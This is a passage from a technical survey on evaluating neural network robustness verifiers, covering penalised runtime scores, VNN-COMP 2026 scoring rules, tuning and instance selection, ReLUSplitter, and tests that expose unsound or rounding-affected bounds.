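| PAR-1 | 64 s | 120 s | A | 0 |
| PAR-2 | 124 s | 150 s | A | 1/2 |
| PAR-10 | 604 s | 390 s | B | 9/10 |
| Count solved instances | 8 | 9 | B | 1 |

B overtakes A when the penalty for A's extra timeout, 300 × k seconds, exceeds the 860 seconds by which A is faster on solved instances. That happens at k = 2.87. If the method with fewer timeouts already leads under PAR-1, no larger penalty can change the order. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports that three methods keep the same order under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But the methods that solved more instances (213, 175 and 89 out of 240) also had lower PAR-1 scores, so the larger penalties could not have changed the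 order.

Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, object that the penalty factor is arbitrary. They prove that if someone's preferences between solvers meet six conditions, such as being transitive and never favouring a slower answer, that person prefers the solver with the highest average value per run. The value is 1 for an immediate answer, never rises with time, and is 0 for a timeout. Rescaled to this form, PAR-k gives an answer at time t the value 1 − t/(kT), which produces the last column of the table. PAR-2 is therefore the right rule for someone who thinks an answer just before the timeout is worth half as much as an immediate one, but few papers that use PAR-2 argue for that valuation.

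Graham and colleagues also note that a penalised runtime can fall when the time limit rises. Under PAR-2, an instance that takes 350 seconds counts as 600 seconds with a 300-second limit, but as 350 seconds with a 400-second limit. Scores computed with different limits are therefore not comparable, even for the same solver on the same machine.

Combining benchmark sets causes a similar problem. In the 2026 verification competition, instances in the text-classification set safenlp have a limit of 20 seconds, while those in the traffic-sign set can have 480. Under PAR-2, one timeout at 480 seconds would add as much to the total score as 24 safenlp timeouts. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) deals with this by rescaling PAR-10 on each set, so that 0 is the score from choosing the fastest solver for each instance and 1 is the score of the best single solver.

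Scoring rules also influence how people build their solvers. In *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), the solver Drifters ranks lower by PAR-2 than by instances solved because it spent 100 seconds preparing each instance. The competition didn't use PAR-2 for its official ranking, and according to the report, Drifters would not have relied on such a fixed delay if it had. Applying a new scoring rule to old results can therefore penalise a choice that was sensible under the original rule.

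### Plotting instances solved against time

A cactus plot compares solvers without requiring a choice of penalty. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) describes it as giving each solver a curve that shows how many instances it solved correctly within a given time. In the ten-instance example, A's curve reaches eight at 5 seconds and stays there, while B's stays at zero until 100 seconds and then jumps to nine. A solves more instances under any time limit between 5 and 100 seconds, and B solves more under any longer limit up to 300 seconds.

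These plots are easy to misread because each solver's instances are sorted by its own running times, so the fiftieth instance on one curve may not be the fiftieth on another. Two solvers that each solve a different half of the test set in the same times have identical curves, although running both would solve everything. A scatter plot of the two solvers' running times on each instance, with timeouts drawn along the edges, would show that they solve different instances.

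If instances have different time limits, the curve is also harder to interpret, because some runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the solver. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial, and call such data censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to solvers for logical formulas, updates the estimated unsolved share each time a run succeeds, using only the runs still in progress. Suppose that of four runs, one succeeds at 10 seconds, one is stopped at 20, one succeeds at 50 and one is stopped at 100. After 10 seconds, 3/4 are unsolved. Just before 50 seconds two runs are still going, and one of them succeeds, so the estimated unsolved share becomes 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The estimated share solved within 50 seconds is therefore 62.5%, compared with the 50% observed.

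This assumes that the run stopped at 20 seconds was no harder than those that continued. That is doubtful for verification benchmarks, because whoever proposes a benchmark set also chooses its time limits, often with its difficulty in mind.

### Certified accuracy as an interval

Certified accuracy counts timeouts as failures, although some of the images that timed out may be robust. With unlimited time, a complete verifier would certify at least the share of images already proved robust and at most that share plus the share that timed out.

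The 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training set comes with unusually good data on this. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results, from which the last column follows by addition:

| Data set and radius | Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
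| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The intervals overlap in all three pairs, so the order within each pair is unsettled. At radius 2/255 the ordinary network leads by 5.76 percentage points, but the wide one has 7.75 points more timeouts. If the same fraction of timeouts is robust for both networks, the wide one is ahead whenever that fraction exceeds 5.76/7.75, or 74%. This is quite possible, because Tjeng and colleagues found that most of the digit images earlier verifiers had left undecided were robust. Those verifiers were weaker and the networks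 were different, so we can't use this result to decide which CIFAR-10 network is more robust, but it is a reason not to assume that the one with more proofs is.

Narrowing the intervals with longer time limits takes a lot of computation. Runs on the six networks timed out 2,994 times, using about 830 hours of computation without reaching a result.

Some evidence suggests that longer time limits rarely change how training methods rank. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods by the Pareto fronts of their networks' ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the final fronts on CIFAR-10 unchanged. At radius 2/255, it reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, a method that mixes IBP bounds with attacked images, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR.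 TinyImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds to keep the fronts unchanged. They suggest that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising limits to verify a few more images.

That is good advice for saving computation, but it does not establish the order of the two networks above. Timeouts count as failures at both time limits, so the experiment shows only that the ranking by number of proofs is the same at both. The ranking could still change if a better verifier resolved the instances that timed out.

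The benchmark contains ten instances per network, chosen by α,β-CROWN's running time: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000 and three that timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (63%). This figure is not an estimate of certified accuracy, because 30% of the instances had previously timed out, compared with 5% of the original images, and some instances were solved by finding a counterexample.

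### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

The competition has to turn thousands of results like these into one ranking. Its regular track had 24 benchmark sets with 3,373 instances, and Ladner and colleagues describe these rules:

- **Time limits.** Whoever proposes a set chooses a limit for each instance. The limits in a set are supposed to add up to no more than six hours.
- **Machines.** Teams choose among three cloud machines of equal cost, one with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, and two with a GPU and fewer CPUs.
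- **Overhead.** The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust its time limits accordingly. It ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, which would matter a lot on safenlp with its 20-second limit.
- **Points.** A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points. A wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns nothing.
- **Normalisation.** On each set, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. The final score is the sum over all sets.

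The scoring gives no bonus for speed. On the first instance of acasxu, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, took 98. Both earned 10 points because they finished within the 116-second limit. In Graham and colleagues' terms, a correct answer is worth 1 until the deadline and 0 after it.

A wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing on an unsettled instance raises the expected total only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. In the results, a negative total on a set counts as a score of zero. On safenlp, the verifier NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points and a score of 0. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89.2 on the set and moved from fourth place overall to third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

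Normalisation stops a set with many instances from dominating, but it makes the value of a correct answer vary widely between sets. For the best tools, a correct answer was worth 0.09 points on safenlp, which has 1,080 instances, and 8.3 points on cersyve, which has 12. Normalisation also makes each tool's score depend on which other tools entered. On a set of vision transformers, a tool called ACT solved all 200 instances, so α,β-CROWN earned 61.5 points for solving 123. It would have earned 100 if ACT had not entered.

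### Why Bright ranked below NNV and CORA

Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier, solved 2,048 instances in the regular track but finished seventh, behind NNV, which solved 1,991 and finished fifth, and CORA, which solved 1,776 and finished sixth. Bright gave no wrong answers, so penalties don't explain its position. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and it entered 11 of the 24 sets.

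| Tool | Solved on Bright's 11 sets | Score on those sets | Solved on the other 13 | Score on those sets | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,794 | 810.7 | 197 | 338.8 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,627 | 729.9 | 149 | 325.6 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,000.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000.5 |

Bright equals or beats NNV on all 11 sets. But 937 of the instances Bright solved come from safenlp, and together they earned 86.8 points. NNV earned almost four times as many points from 197 instances in sets that Bright did not enter.

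Averaging each tool's score over the sets where it has results would reverse the order, giving Bright 91, CORA 81 and NNV 61. This rule would reward teams for entering only the sets that suit them. The official score favours tools that cover many sets, and the raw count favours tools that do well on large sets. The best rule depends on whether a user wants one tool for many kinds of network or the strongest tool for one kind.

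The previous year's results include a similar case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier nnenum solved 1,596 instances and NNV 1,101, but NNV scored higher, 796.4 to 740.3. NNV had results on 15 sets and nnenum on 11. A slightly more lenient check of counterexamples reversed their order by score.

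Small differences in score deserve little weight. In 2026, n2v ranked just below Bright and trailed it by 16 points, less than the value of two correct answers on cersyve. *Competitions in AI* (2023) ranks solvers by repeatedly resampling the test instances and finds that large groups of them are statistically tied under standard competition settings.

The score is an even weaker guide to the tightness of bounds. About half of Bright's answers (1,022) were counterexamples, which usually come from an attack and need no bound. Bright's lead over NNV disappears if we count only proofs, since Bright had 1,026 and NNV had 1,028. On cifar100, NNV reported 93 proofs to Bright's 89 but scored lower because it found only 12 counterexamples to Bright's 33. Even the proof counts need care here, because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

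Proofs also depend on much more than the initial bounds. SuperSimple, which its author entered as a baseline, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library (auto_LiRPA) for bound propagation, proved 1,982. Most of the difference probably comes from α,β-CROWN's additional methods, including branch and bound, extra constraints and MILP on small networks, although it also ran on a GPU while SuperSimple used only CPUs. On a set of malware classifiers, where simple bounds are already tight enough, the two tools proved 120 and 121 properties.

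## Settings, tuning and the choice of test instances

Naming a verifier leaves many of its settings unspecified. Two people can run α-CROWN on the same network and get different bounds because one allowed more gradient steps. Careful studies can also rank the same verifiers differently because they used different test images.

### Settings that the name leaves open

| Setting | What it affects |
|---|---|
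| Number of optimiser steps | How close α-CROWN's slopes get to the best ones |
| Learning rate | How far the slopes move in each step |
| Starting slopes | Where the optimisation begins, and sometimes which local optimum it reaches |
| Intermediate bounds | Which hidden neurons count as unstable, and how loose their relaxations are |
| Branching rule | Which neuron or input branch and bound splits next |
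| Solver options | How fast an LP or MILP solver works, and so what bound it has at the deadline |

The two-neuron network shows the effect of the first three. Suppose both neurons share one slope α, so the upper bound on the margin is 1 + 2εα. At ε = 0.3, a plain gradient step lowers α by 0.6 times the learning rate. If α starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, five steps lower α to 0.7, and the computed range is [0.1, 1.42]. With a learning rate of 0.5, α reaches zero by the fourth step and the range is [0.1, 1]. Starting from α = 0 gives the same range with no steps, and a paper could describe any of these runs as α-CROWN.

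The branching rule can decide whether a proof succeeds. At ε = 0.35, CROWN's lower bound for the whole box is −0.05. Splitting on the sign of z1 leaves the bound unchanged, while halving the box along x2 raises it to 0.07, which proves the input robust. With three parts instead of two, splitting on signs gives the better bound. Using the signs of both neurons gives the exact minimum, 0.3, while three slices along x2 give 0.125. The better rule therefore depends on how many splits the time limit allows.

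### How much tuning can change

*Cubing for Tuning* (2025) measured the effect of tuning on Marabou, a verifier based on a logic solver. The method breaks hard instances into smaller subproblems, called cubes, and looks for settings that work well on 30 of them. It then checks those settings on 15 harder cubes. In sequential runs, the tuned Marabou solved roughly twice as many instances as the default on the NAP benchmark family. On the AltLoop family, it was more than twice as fast.

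The gain from tuning depended on the baseline. With eight cores and a one-hour limit, tuning raised the number of NAP instances solved by one parallel version from 163 to 216, out of 235. DNCMarabou, a different parallel version, also solved 216 but took about twelve times as long in total as the tuned version.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests a branching rule that looks several splits ahead before choosing one. On the nn4sys benchmark, changing the search depth and the number of candidate splits had little effect on Marabou, except in one configuration where choosing the splits took too much time.

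These studies measured solved instances and running time. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, measured the bounds themselves. For sigmoid and tanh networks, CROWN has to choose the points at which its lines touch the curve. They replaced its usual search for these points with one controlled by two numbers, a starting point and a multiplier that moves the point until the line is valid. An automatic configuration program then tried 150 pairs of numbers on each image and kept the pair with the best lower bound. The baseline was CROWN with default settings, which included slope optimisation for the sigmoid networks. These are five of the 16 combinations of network and radius, with 100 images each:

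| Network | Radius | Default bound | Tuned bound | Certified, default | Certified, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0313 | −15.611 | −5.506 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0078 | −0.709 | −0.702 | 29 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, sigmoid | 0.0039 | −6.731 | −5.915 | 5 | 8 |
| MNIST, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.06 | −0.110 | −0.070 | 54 | 54 |
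| CIFAR-10, convolutional, tanh | 0.0157 | −44.504 | −33.723 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 25%, but the first row's 184% makes up nearly half the sum used to compute that average, and the median improvement is 12%. The percentages also use the tuned bound as the denominator. Dividing by the default bound instead reduces the first row's improvement to 65% and the average to about 15%.

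Over all 16 combinations, tuning raised the number of certified images from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. Most of the improved bounds were still far below zero. The largest improvement led to one more certified image, while a change of 0.007 in the second row led to two more.

Tuning on each test image is legitimate here because any valid line gives a sound bound, so the best of 150 bounds is also sound. But the comparison is unfair in computing time, since the tuned method runs 150 trials per image and the baseline runs once. With the extra time, the baseline could have split the instance with branch and bound, which might have certified more than eight further images.

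### Default settings or equal tuning

There are two defensible ways to choose settings for a comparison. One is to run every verifier with its defaults, which shows what an ordinary user would get. This takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but it favors verifiers whose defaults happen to suit the benchmark. The other is to tune every verifier with the same effort on one set of instances and test it on another. This comes closer to showing what each method can do, though the result depends on the tuning budget and on which settings the tuning may change.

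Tuning on separate instances matters when one setting is used for many inputs. If someone tries ten equally good settings on 100 test images, the scores will differ somewhat by chance, and the highest score will overstate how well that setting would do on new images. Tuning on other images removes this bias.

Comparing a carefully tuned new method against untuned baselines is unfair. This is easy to do by accident, since researchers try many settings while developing their own method and then run the baselines with their default settings. They can guard against this by reporting how many settings they tried for each method, on which instances, and what they were trying to improve.

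The verification competition allows a third arrangement, in which each team tunes its own tool. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) says that the rules explicitly permitted tuning for each benchmark set and implicitly permitted it for each network. This lets people who know a tool well show its best performance, but it doesn't ensure that every team puts the same effort into tuning. The paper notes that performance can vary significantly with the settings, which users without in-depth knowledge of a tool may struggle to choose. It suggests restricting tuning in future to encourage tools that tune themselves.

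The 2026 competition still used settings supplied by the teams. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NNV's developers adapt its procedure to each benchmark set, while NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on all of them without tuning. The two tools finished next to each other in the ranking, but NeuralSAT's score is probably a better guide to the results a new user would get.

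### König and colleagues' comparison with default settings

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a separate 2024 study, König and colleagues followed the first policy. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested 100 images on each. They ran eight complete verifiers, five for CPUs and three for GPUs, with default settings and a limit of 3,600 seconds per query. The main analysis used a perturbation radius of 0.012.

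They argue that the number of solved instances doesn't show how much a verifier adds to the others, so they also report each one's marginal contribution and Shapley value. Both start from s(V), the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V can solve. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of instances that would be lost without it:

s(V) − s(V without v)

Suppose verifier A solves 80 instances and verifier B solves 70, including 60 that A also solves. Together they solve 90. Removing A leaves 70, so A's marginal contribution is 20. Removing B leaves 80, so B's is 10.

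A verifier's Shapley value is the average number of solved instances it adds, taken over every order in which the verifiers could join the set. A adds 80 instances if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 50. B adds 70 or 10, so its value is 40. The two values add up to 90, the total number of instances solved. A simpler way to get the same values is to give each solved instance one point and divide it equally among the verifiers that solve it.

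Marginal contribution is very sensitive to near-copies. If we add a verifier C that solves the same instances as A, the contributions of A and C both fall to zero, because either can replace the other. B's stays at 10, so B is now the only verifier with a nonzero contribution, although it solves the fewest instances. All three verifiers now have a Shapley value of 30.

The study reports both measures as shares of their totals. These are the results for the CPU verifiers on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances for each data set:

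| Verifier | CIFAR-10 solved | Marginal share | Shapley share | MNIST solved | Marginal share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 915 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| VeriNet | 841 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Marabou | 400 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| nnenum | 76 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

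On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved only 9% more instances than VeriNet but has nearly four times its marginal share. The marginal share exaggerates the difference because it counts only instances that exactly one verifier solved. The five verifiers together solved 972 instances, and VeriNet missed 131 of those, so at most 131 were solved by Neurify alone. If those make up 75% of the instances that only one verifier solved, there are at most about 175 such instances. The Shapley shares, 0.42 for Neurify and 0.34 for VeriNet, give a better idea of how the two compare overall.

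Neurify and VeriNet complement each other, so a user with a fixed amount of processor time would do better to run both than to run Neurify alone. Running each for 1,800 seconds would solve 963 instances, 48 more than Neurify solves in 3,600 seconds.

The GPU results show the effect of near-copies on real data. On the MNIST ReLU networks, β-CROWN solved 2,247 instances, more than either competitor, and had the highest Shapley share of the three, at 0.42. Yet its marginal share was 0.00, because almost all of those instances were also solved by at least one competitor.

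None of these figures measures tightness directly. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, the CPU verifiers solved 972 instances, 946 by finding a counterexample and 26 by proof. Neurify's lead over VeriNet therefore depends mostly on how well each verifier finds counterexamples. The MNIST results are better evidence about bounds, because 1,744 of the 1,913 solved instances were proofs.

The default setup also fails to separate software problems from weaknesses in the algorithms. Neurify and VeriNet each failed on 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances because of errors unrelated to time or memory, such as unsupported network structures. Of the remaining 1,100, Neurify solved 83% and VeriNet 76%. On MNIST, many of Neurify's failures occurred because the images were stored with three dimensions and it accepts only two or four. The study ran the CPU verifiers through a common interface, DNNV, whose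 version of VeriNet was older than the standalone program. These problems matter to someone choosing a tool today, but developers could fix many of them without tightening the bounds.

The radius also affects how much credit each verifier gets. At a radius of 0.012, Marabou's marginal share on MNIST was 0.19 and Neurify's was 0.25. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou's share was 0.44 and Neurify's was 0.12, because Marabou did better relative to the others at larger radii.

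### An equal-tuning study of certified training

The clearest example of the second policy compares methods for training networks rather than verifying them. Certified training methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and the method with the best published score may be the one whose settings were tuned most thoroughly. In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kaulen and colleagues note that most earlier studies chose settings by hand and did not disclose the tuning procedure or its objective. An earlier benchmark, CTBench, used a more systematic search but optimised only certified accuracy.

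Kaulen and colleagues gave every training method the same evaluation budget and used an automatic search with three random seeds. The search covered all plausible values, not only those that had worked before. For example, it could choose up to five epochs of ordinary training before certified training, whereas related work had used at most one. Complete verification would have taken too much computation to run on every trial, so the search used certified accuracy from a less computationally demanding incomplete verifier instead.

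For most methods, the search found settings that beat the published results on both ordinary and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations underestimated older methods in particular, and that recent advances are smaller than reported, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

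The same procedure applies to verifiers, because they also have many settings and researchers also know their own method best. A comparison could give each verifier the same number of tuning hours, allow a wide range of values for each setting, and publish the whole curve of bounds against time. The results above don't show which verifier has the tightest bounds, or that published comparisons of verifiers contain equally large errors.

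Tuning with a faster substitute for the full evaluation requires more caution with verifiers. If someone tunes branch and bound with a limit of 10 seconds per instance, the tuning will favour settings that give loose, fast bounds, which may do badly with a limit of an hour. The tuning runs should therefore use the final time limit, or the best few settings should be checked at that limit.

### Which inputs to test

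Robustness studies usually leave out images that the network misclassifies, because the unperturbed image is already a counterexample. Including them can inflate the number of solved instances. If a network misclassifies 40% of the images, a program could solve 40% of the instances just by running the network once on each image. Leaving out misclassified images is sensible for comparing verifiers, as long as the paper reports how many were removed.

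Many studies use the first 100 images of the test set, as the sigmoid study did. This choice is easy to reproduce and prevents anyone from picking images that suit a new method. But if researchers keep developing methods on the same 100 images, they may gradually tune their settings to those images. A fresh random sample with a published seed is just as reproducible and avoids this problem.

Instances that all the compared verifiers solve, or that none solves, don't affect their ranking by number solved. In König and colleagues' MNIST test of three GPU verifiers, all three solved 948 of the 2,500 ReLU instances and none solved 192, so the other 1,360 determined the ranking. Researchers can save time by dropping instances that all the verifiers solve, because this lowers every count by the same amount. But dropping the instances that one particular verifier solves can reverse the ranking.

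Suppose CROWN proves 60 of 100 images robust and another method proves 55, including 45 that CROWN also proves. CROWN leads by five. If we make the test harder by removing the images that CROWN proves, 40 remain. The other method proves 10 of them and CROWN proves none.

Several competition benchmarks use this kind of filter. The α,β-CROWN team proposed sets based on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformers, and removed instances that plain CROWN or a similar method could verify. They did this to make the sets more challenging, which is reasonable for a competition between branch-and-bound tools, but it makes the sets unsuitable for estimating certified accuracy or comparing CROWN with another fast method.

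For the vision transformers, the developers also used PGD with 1,000 restarts to find and remove most instances with counterexamples, so that set almost exclusively tests whether tools can prove properties. The CIFAR-100 set still includes some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools.

Participants also propose many of the benchmark sets, and a set enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the regular track's 24 sets, one of them with outside collaborators. People tend to propose networks that their own tools can load and problems that they have already studied, but this doesn't guarantee success, since another tool beat α,β-CROWN on the vision transformers. Reporting each team's results without the sets it proposed would show how much proposing them helps.

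### Networks trained against one verifier's bound

The choice of networks can also favour one verifier, because training a network against a verifier's bound tends to make that bound tight. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues describe the drop in certified accuracy under other verifiers as a misalignment between training and verification. In their experiments, the LP verifier certified far fewer images on the SDP-trained digit classifier than on the LP-trained one.

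The LP verifier's low score on the first network reflects how that network was trained as well as how loose the LP relaxation is. Its high score on the second doesn't mean it would do well on an ordinary network. The CIFAR-100 set has a similar problem, because its developers used CROWN when training the networks.

A fair test should include networks from several training methods and report each group separately, because an average over all the networks depends on how many come from each group. For example, if nine of ten networks were trained with IBP, IBP would look much tighter than it is on most classifiers.

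### Making old instances harder with ReLUSplitter

Benchmarks also go out of date as verifiers improve. New networks can be collected, but their correct answers may be unknown. ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, instead makes existing instances harder to verify without changing the function the network computes. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

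A small example shows how this is possible. Let x lie in [−0.4, 0.4], let h = ReLU(x + 1), and let the margin be h − x − 0.9. The input to the ReLU is always positive, so h = x + 1 and the margin is exactly 0.1. CROWN finds this value because the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. Now use the identity

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

to rewrite the neuron as h = ReLU(1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)). The network computes the same function for every x, but it has two new neurons, both unstable. CROWN with its default slope now gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin. With the best slope, 1/2, the bound is −0.1, which still doesn't prove the property. Complete branch and bound can recover the exact answer, but it has to split the new neurons first.

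The competition's ReLUSplitter set contains instances from four older sets, including acasxu, along with versions that use rewritten networks. The rewritten instances get three times the time limit. Since rewriting doesn't change the function, any verdict known for an original instance also applies to its harder version. Running both versions shows how much a verifier's performance drops when only the number of unstable neurons changes.

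The added difficulty is artificial, though. A verifier could recognise pairs such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and merge them again, which would raise its score on these instances without helping on ordinary networks. Unstable neurons in trained networks may also interact differently, so a good result on rewritten instances needs support from results on unaltered networks.

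## When a tighter bound is wrong

All the usual measures of tightness assume that the bounds are valid. If a program returns a lower bound above the true minimum margin m*, it scores better than any sound verifier can. Suppose a programmer implements CROWN for the two-neuron network but forgets the constant ε in each upper line, z/2 + ε. The program computes m ≥ 1 − z1/2 − z2/2 = 1 − x1 and reports a lower bound of 1 − ε, which is above m* = 1 − 2ε.

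| Measure | α-CROWN | Exact verifier | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound at ε = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Output width at ε = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gap m* − L at ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Certified radius | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inputs certified at ε = 0.4 (c = 0.5, 1 and 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The faulty program has the best figure in every row. For radii between 0.5 and 1, it also certifies the input as robust when it isn't. Only the negative gap reveals the error, and seeing it requires knowing m* and keeping the sign. A table of absolute gaps would show 0.3 for the faulty program, the same as for α-CROWN.

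### Comparing the bound with an attack

When both bounds are valid, L ≤ m* ≤ A, so if L is above the attack bound A, at least one of them is wrong. This check takes almost no extra work because most studies run an attack anyway. At ε = 0.3, PGD normally finds the true minimum of 0.4, so the faulty bound of 0.7 fails the check.

A weak attack can let the error through. If PGD stops halfway to the edge of the box, it returns A = 0.7, which equals the faulty bound, so the check finds nothing wrong. If it starts in the flat wedge, it returns A = 1. In general, suppose a mistake raises the bound from L to L + e. The check catches it only if

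e > (m* − L) + (A − m*).

An attack exposes a mistake only if the mistake is larger than the verifier's looseness and the attack's weakness combined, so a large mistake can go undetected if the verifier is loose. If the programmer forgets the constant for only one of the two neurons, the program returns 1 − 2ε, which happens to be the exact minimum. No check on that output can expose the mistake, but the same code may give invalid bounds on another network.

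Checking the hidden neurons as well would expose the faulty upper line. At the corner x1 = x2 = ε, the first neuron outputs 2ε, but the line allows at most ε. ACT, one of the 2026 competition tools, includes a similar check. According to the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its own bounds.

### Coding errors, rounding and the code that runs

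A mistake outside the bound calculation can also produce a false proof. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, found such a mistake in a popular verifier, which they don't name. A robustness proof has to rule out every rival class, but the verifier's MILP step checked the classes one at a time and appeared to return only the last result. If an allowed change could make the network classify an eight as a two but not as a nine, and the nine was checked last, the verifier could report the image as robust. The developers have since fixed this, and the verifier now reports a proof only after ruling out every rival class. It reports "unknown" if it finds no counterexample but can't rule out every class.

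Rounding can make a bound invalid even if the code follows the algorithm correctly. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1. A verifier can therefore compute a different margin from a program that adds the same terms in another order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the sign of a margin close to zero. A verifier can protect its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs.

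The network itself also rounds when it runs, so it can behave differently from the real-valued function a verifier analyses. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the second number past 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up by enough to make the quotient fall. A correct proof that the mathematical function never decreases would therefore not hold for the code.

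The file formats used to exchange networks between programs leave out many details of how a network will run, such as the order of additions. The hardware may also use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Manino and colleagues therefore argue for verifying the code itself, and they built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test whether existing tools can do this. It contains 912 C programs with known verdicts, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions of one variable, they established the verdict by trying every possible 32-bit input. Only 44 of the 57 properties they wrote for activation functions held.

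Eight general-purpose software verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs on average and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. Manino and colleagues suspected that missing definitions of mathematical functions such as tanh were partly to blame, but supplying them helped only slightly. The results show that verifying the deployed code is not yet a practical way to confirm proofs from CROWN or MILP. They don't give an error rate for CROWN or MILP themselves, because the eight tools analyse C code and are not built for neural networks. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared.

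### Instances that are robust by construction

An attack can expose a false proof only by finding a counterexample. Another way to test verifiers is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. Troxell and colleagues do this with VeriStress-GT, a collection of nine methods for generating robust instances of adjustable difficulty. One of them, called mutually exclusive activation patterns, works as follows:

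1. Choose a direction w and a small positive number γ. For an unperturbed input x0, define two neuron inputs, z1 = γ + w·(x − x0) and z2 = γ − w·(x − x0).
2. Their sum is 2γ for every x, so at least one of them is always γ or more.
3. Apply a ReLU to each and take the larger result, r. It is never less than γ.
4. Repeat this for several pairs. Make the smallest r the score of the correct class, and set every other score to zero.

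The margin is therefore at least γ for every input. ReLU layers can compute the maximum and minimum exactly; for example, max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

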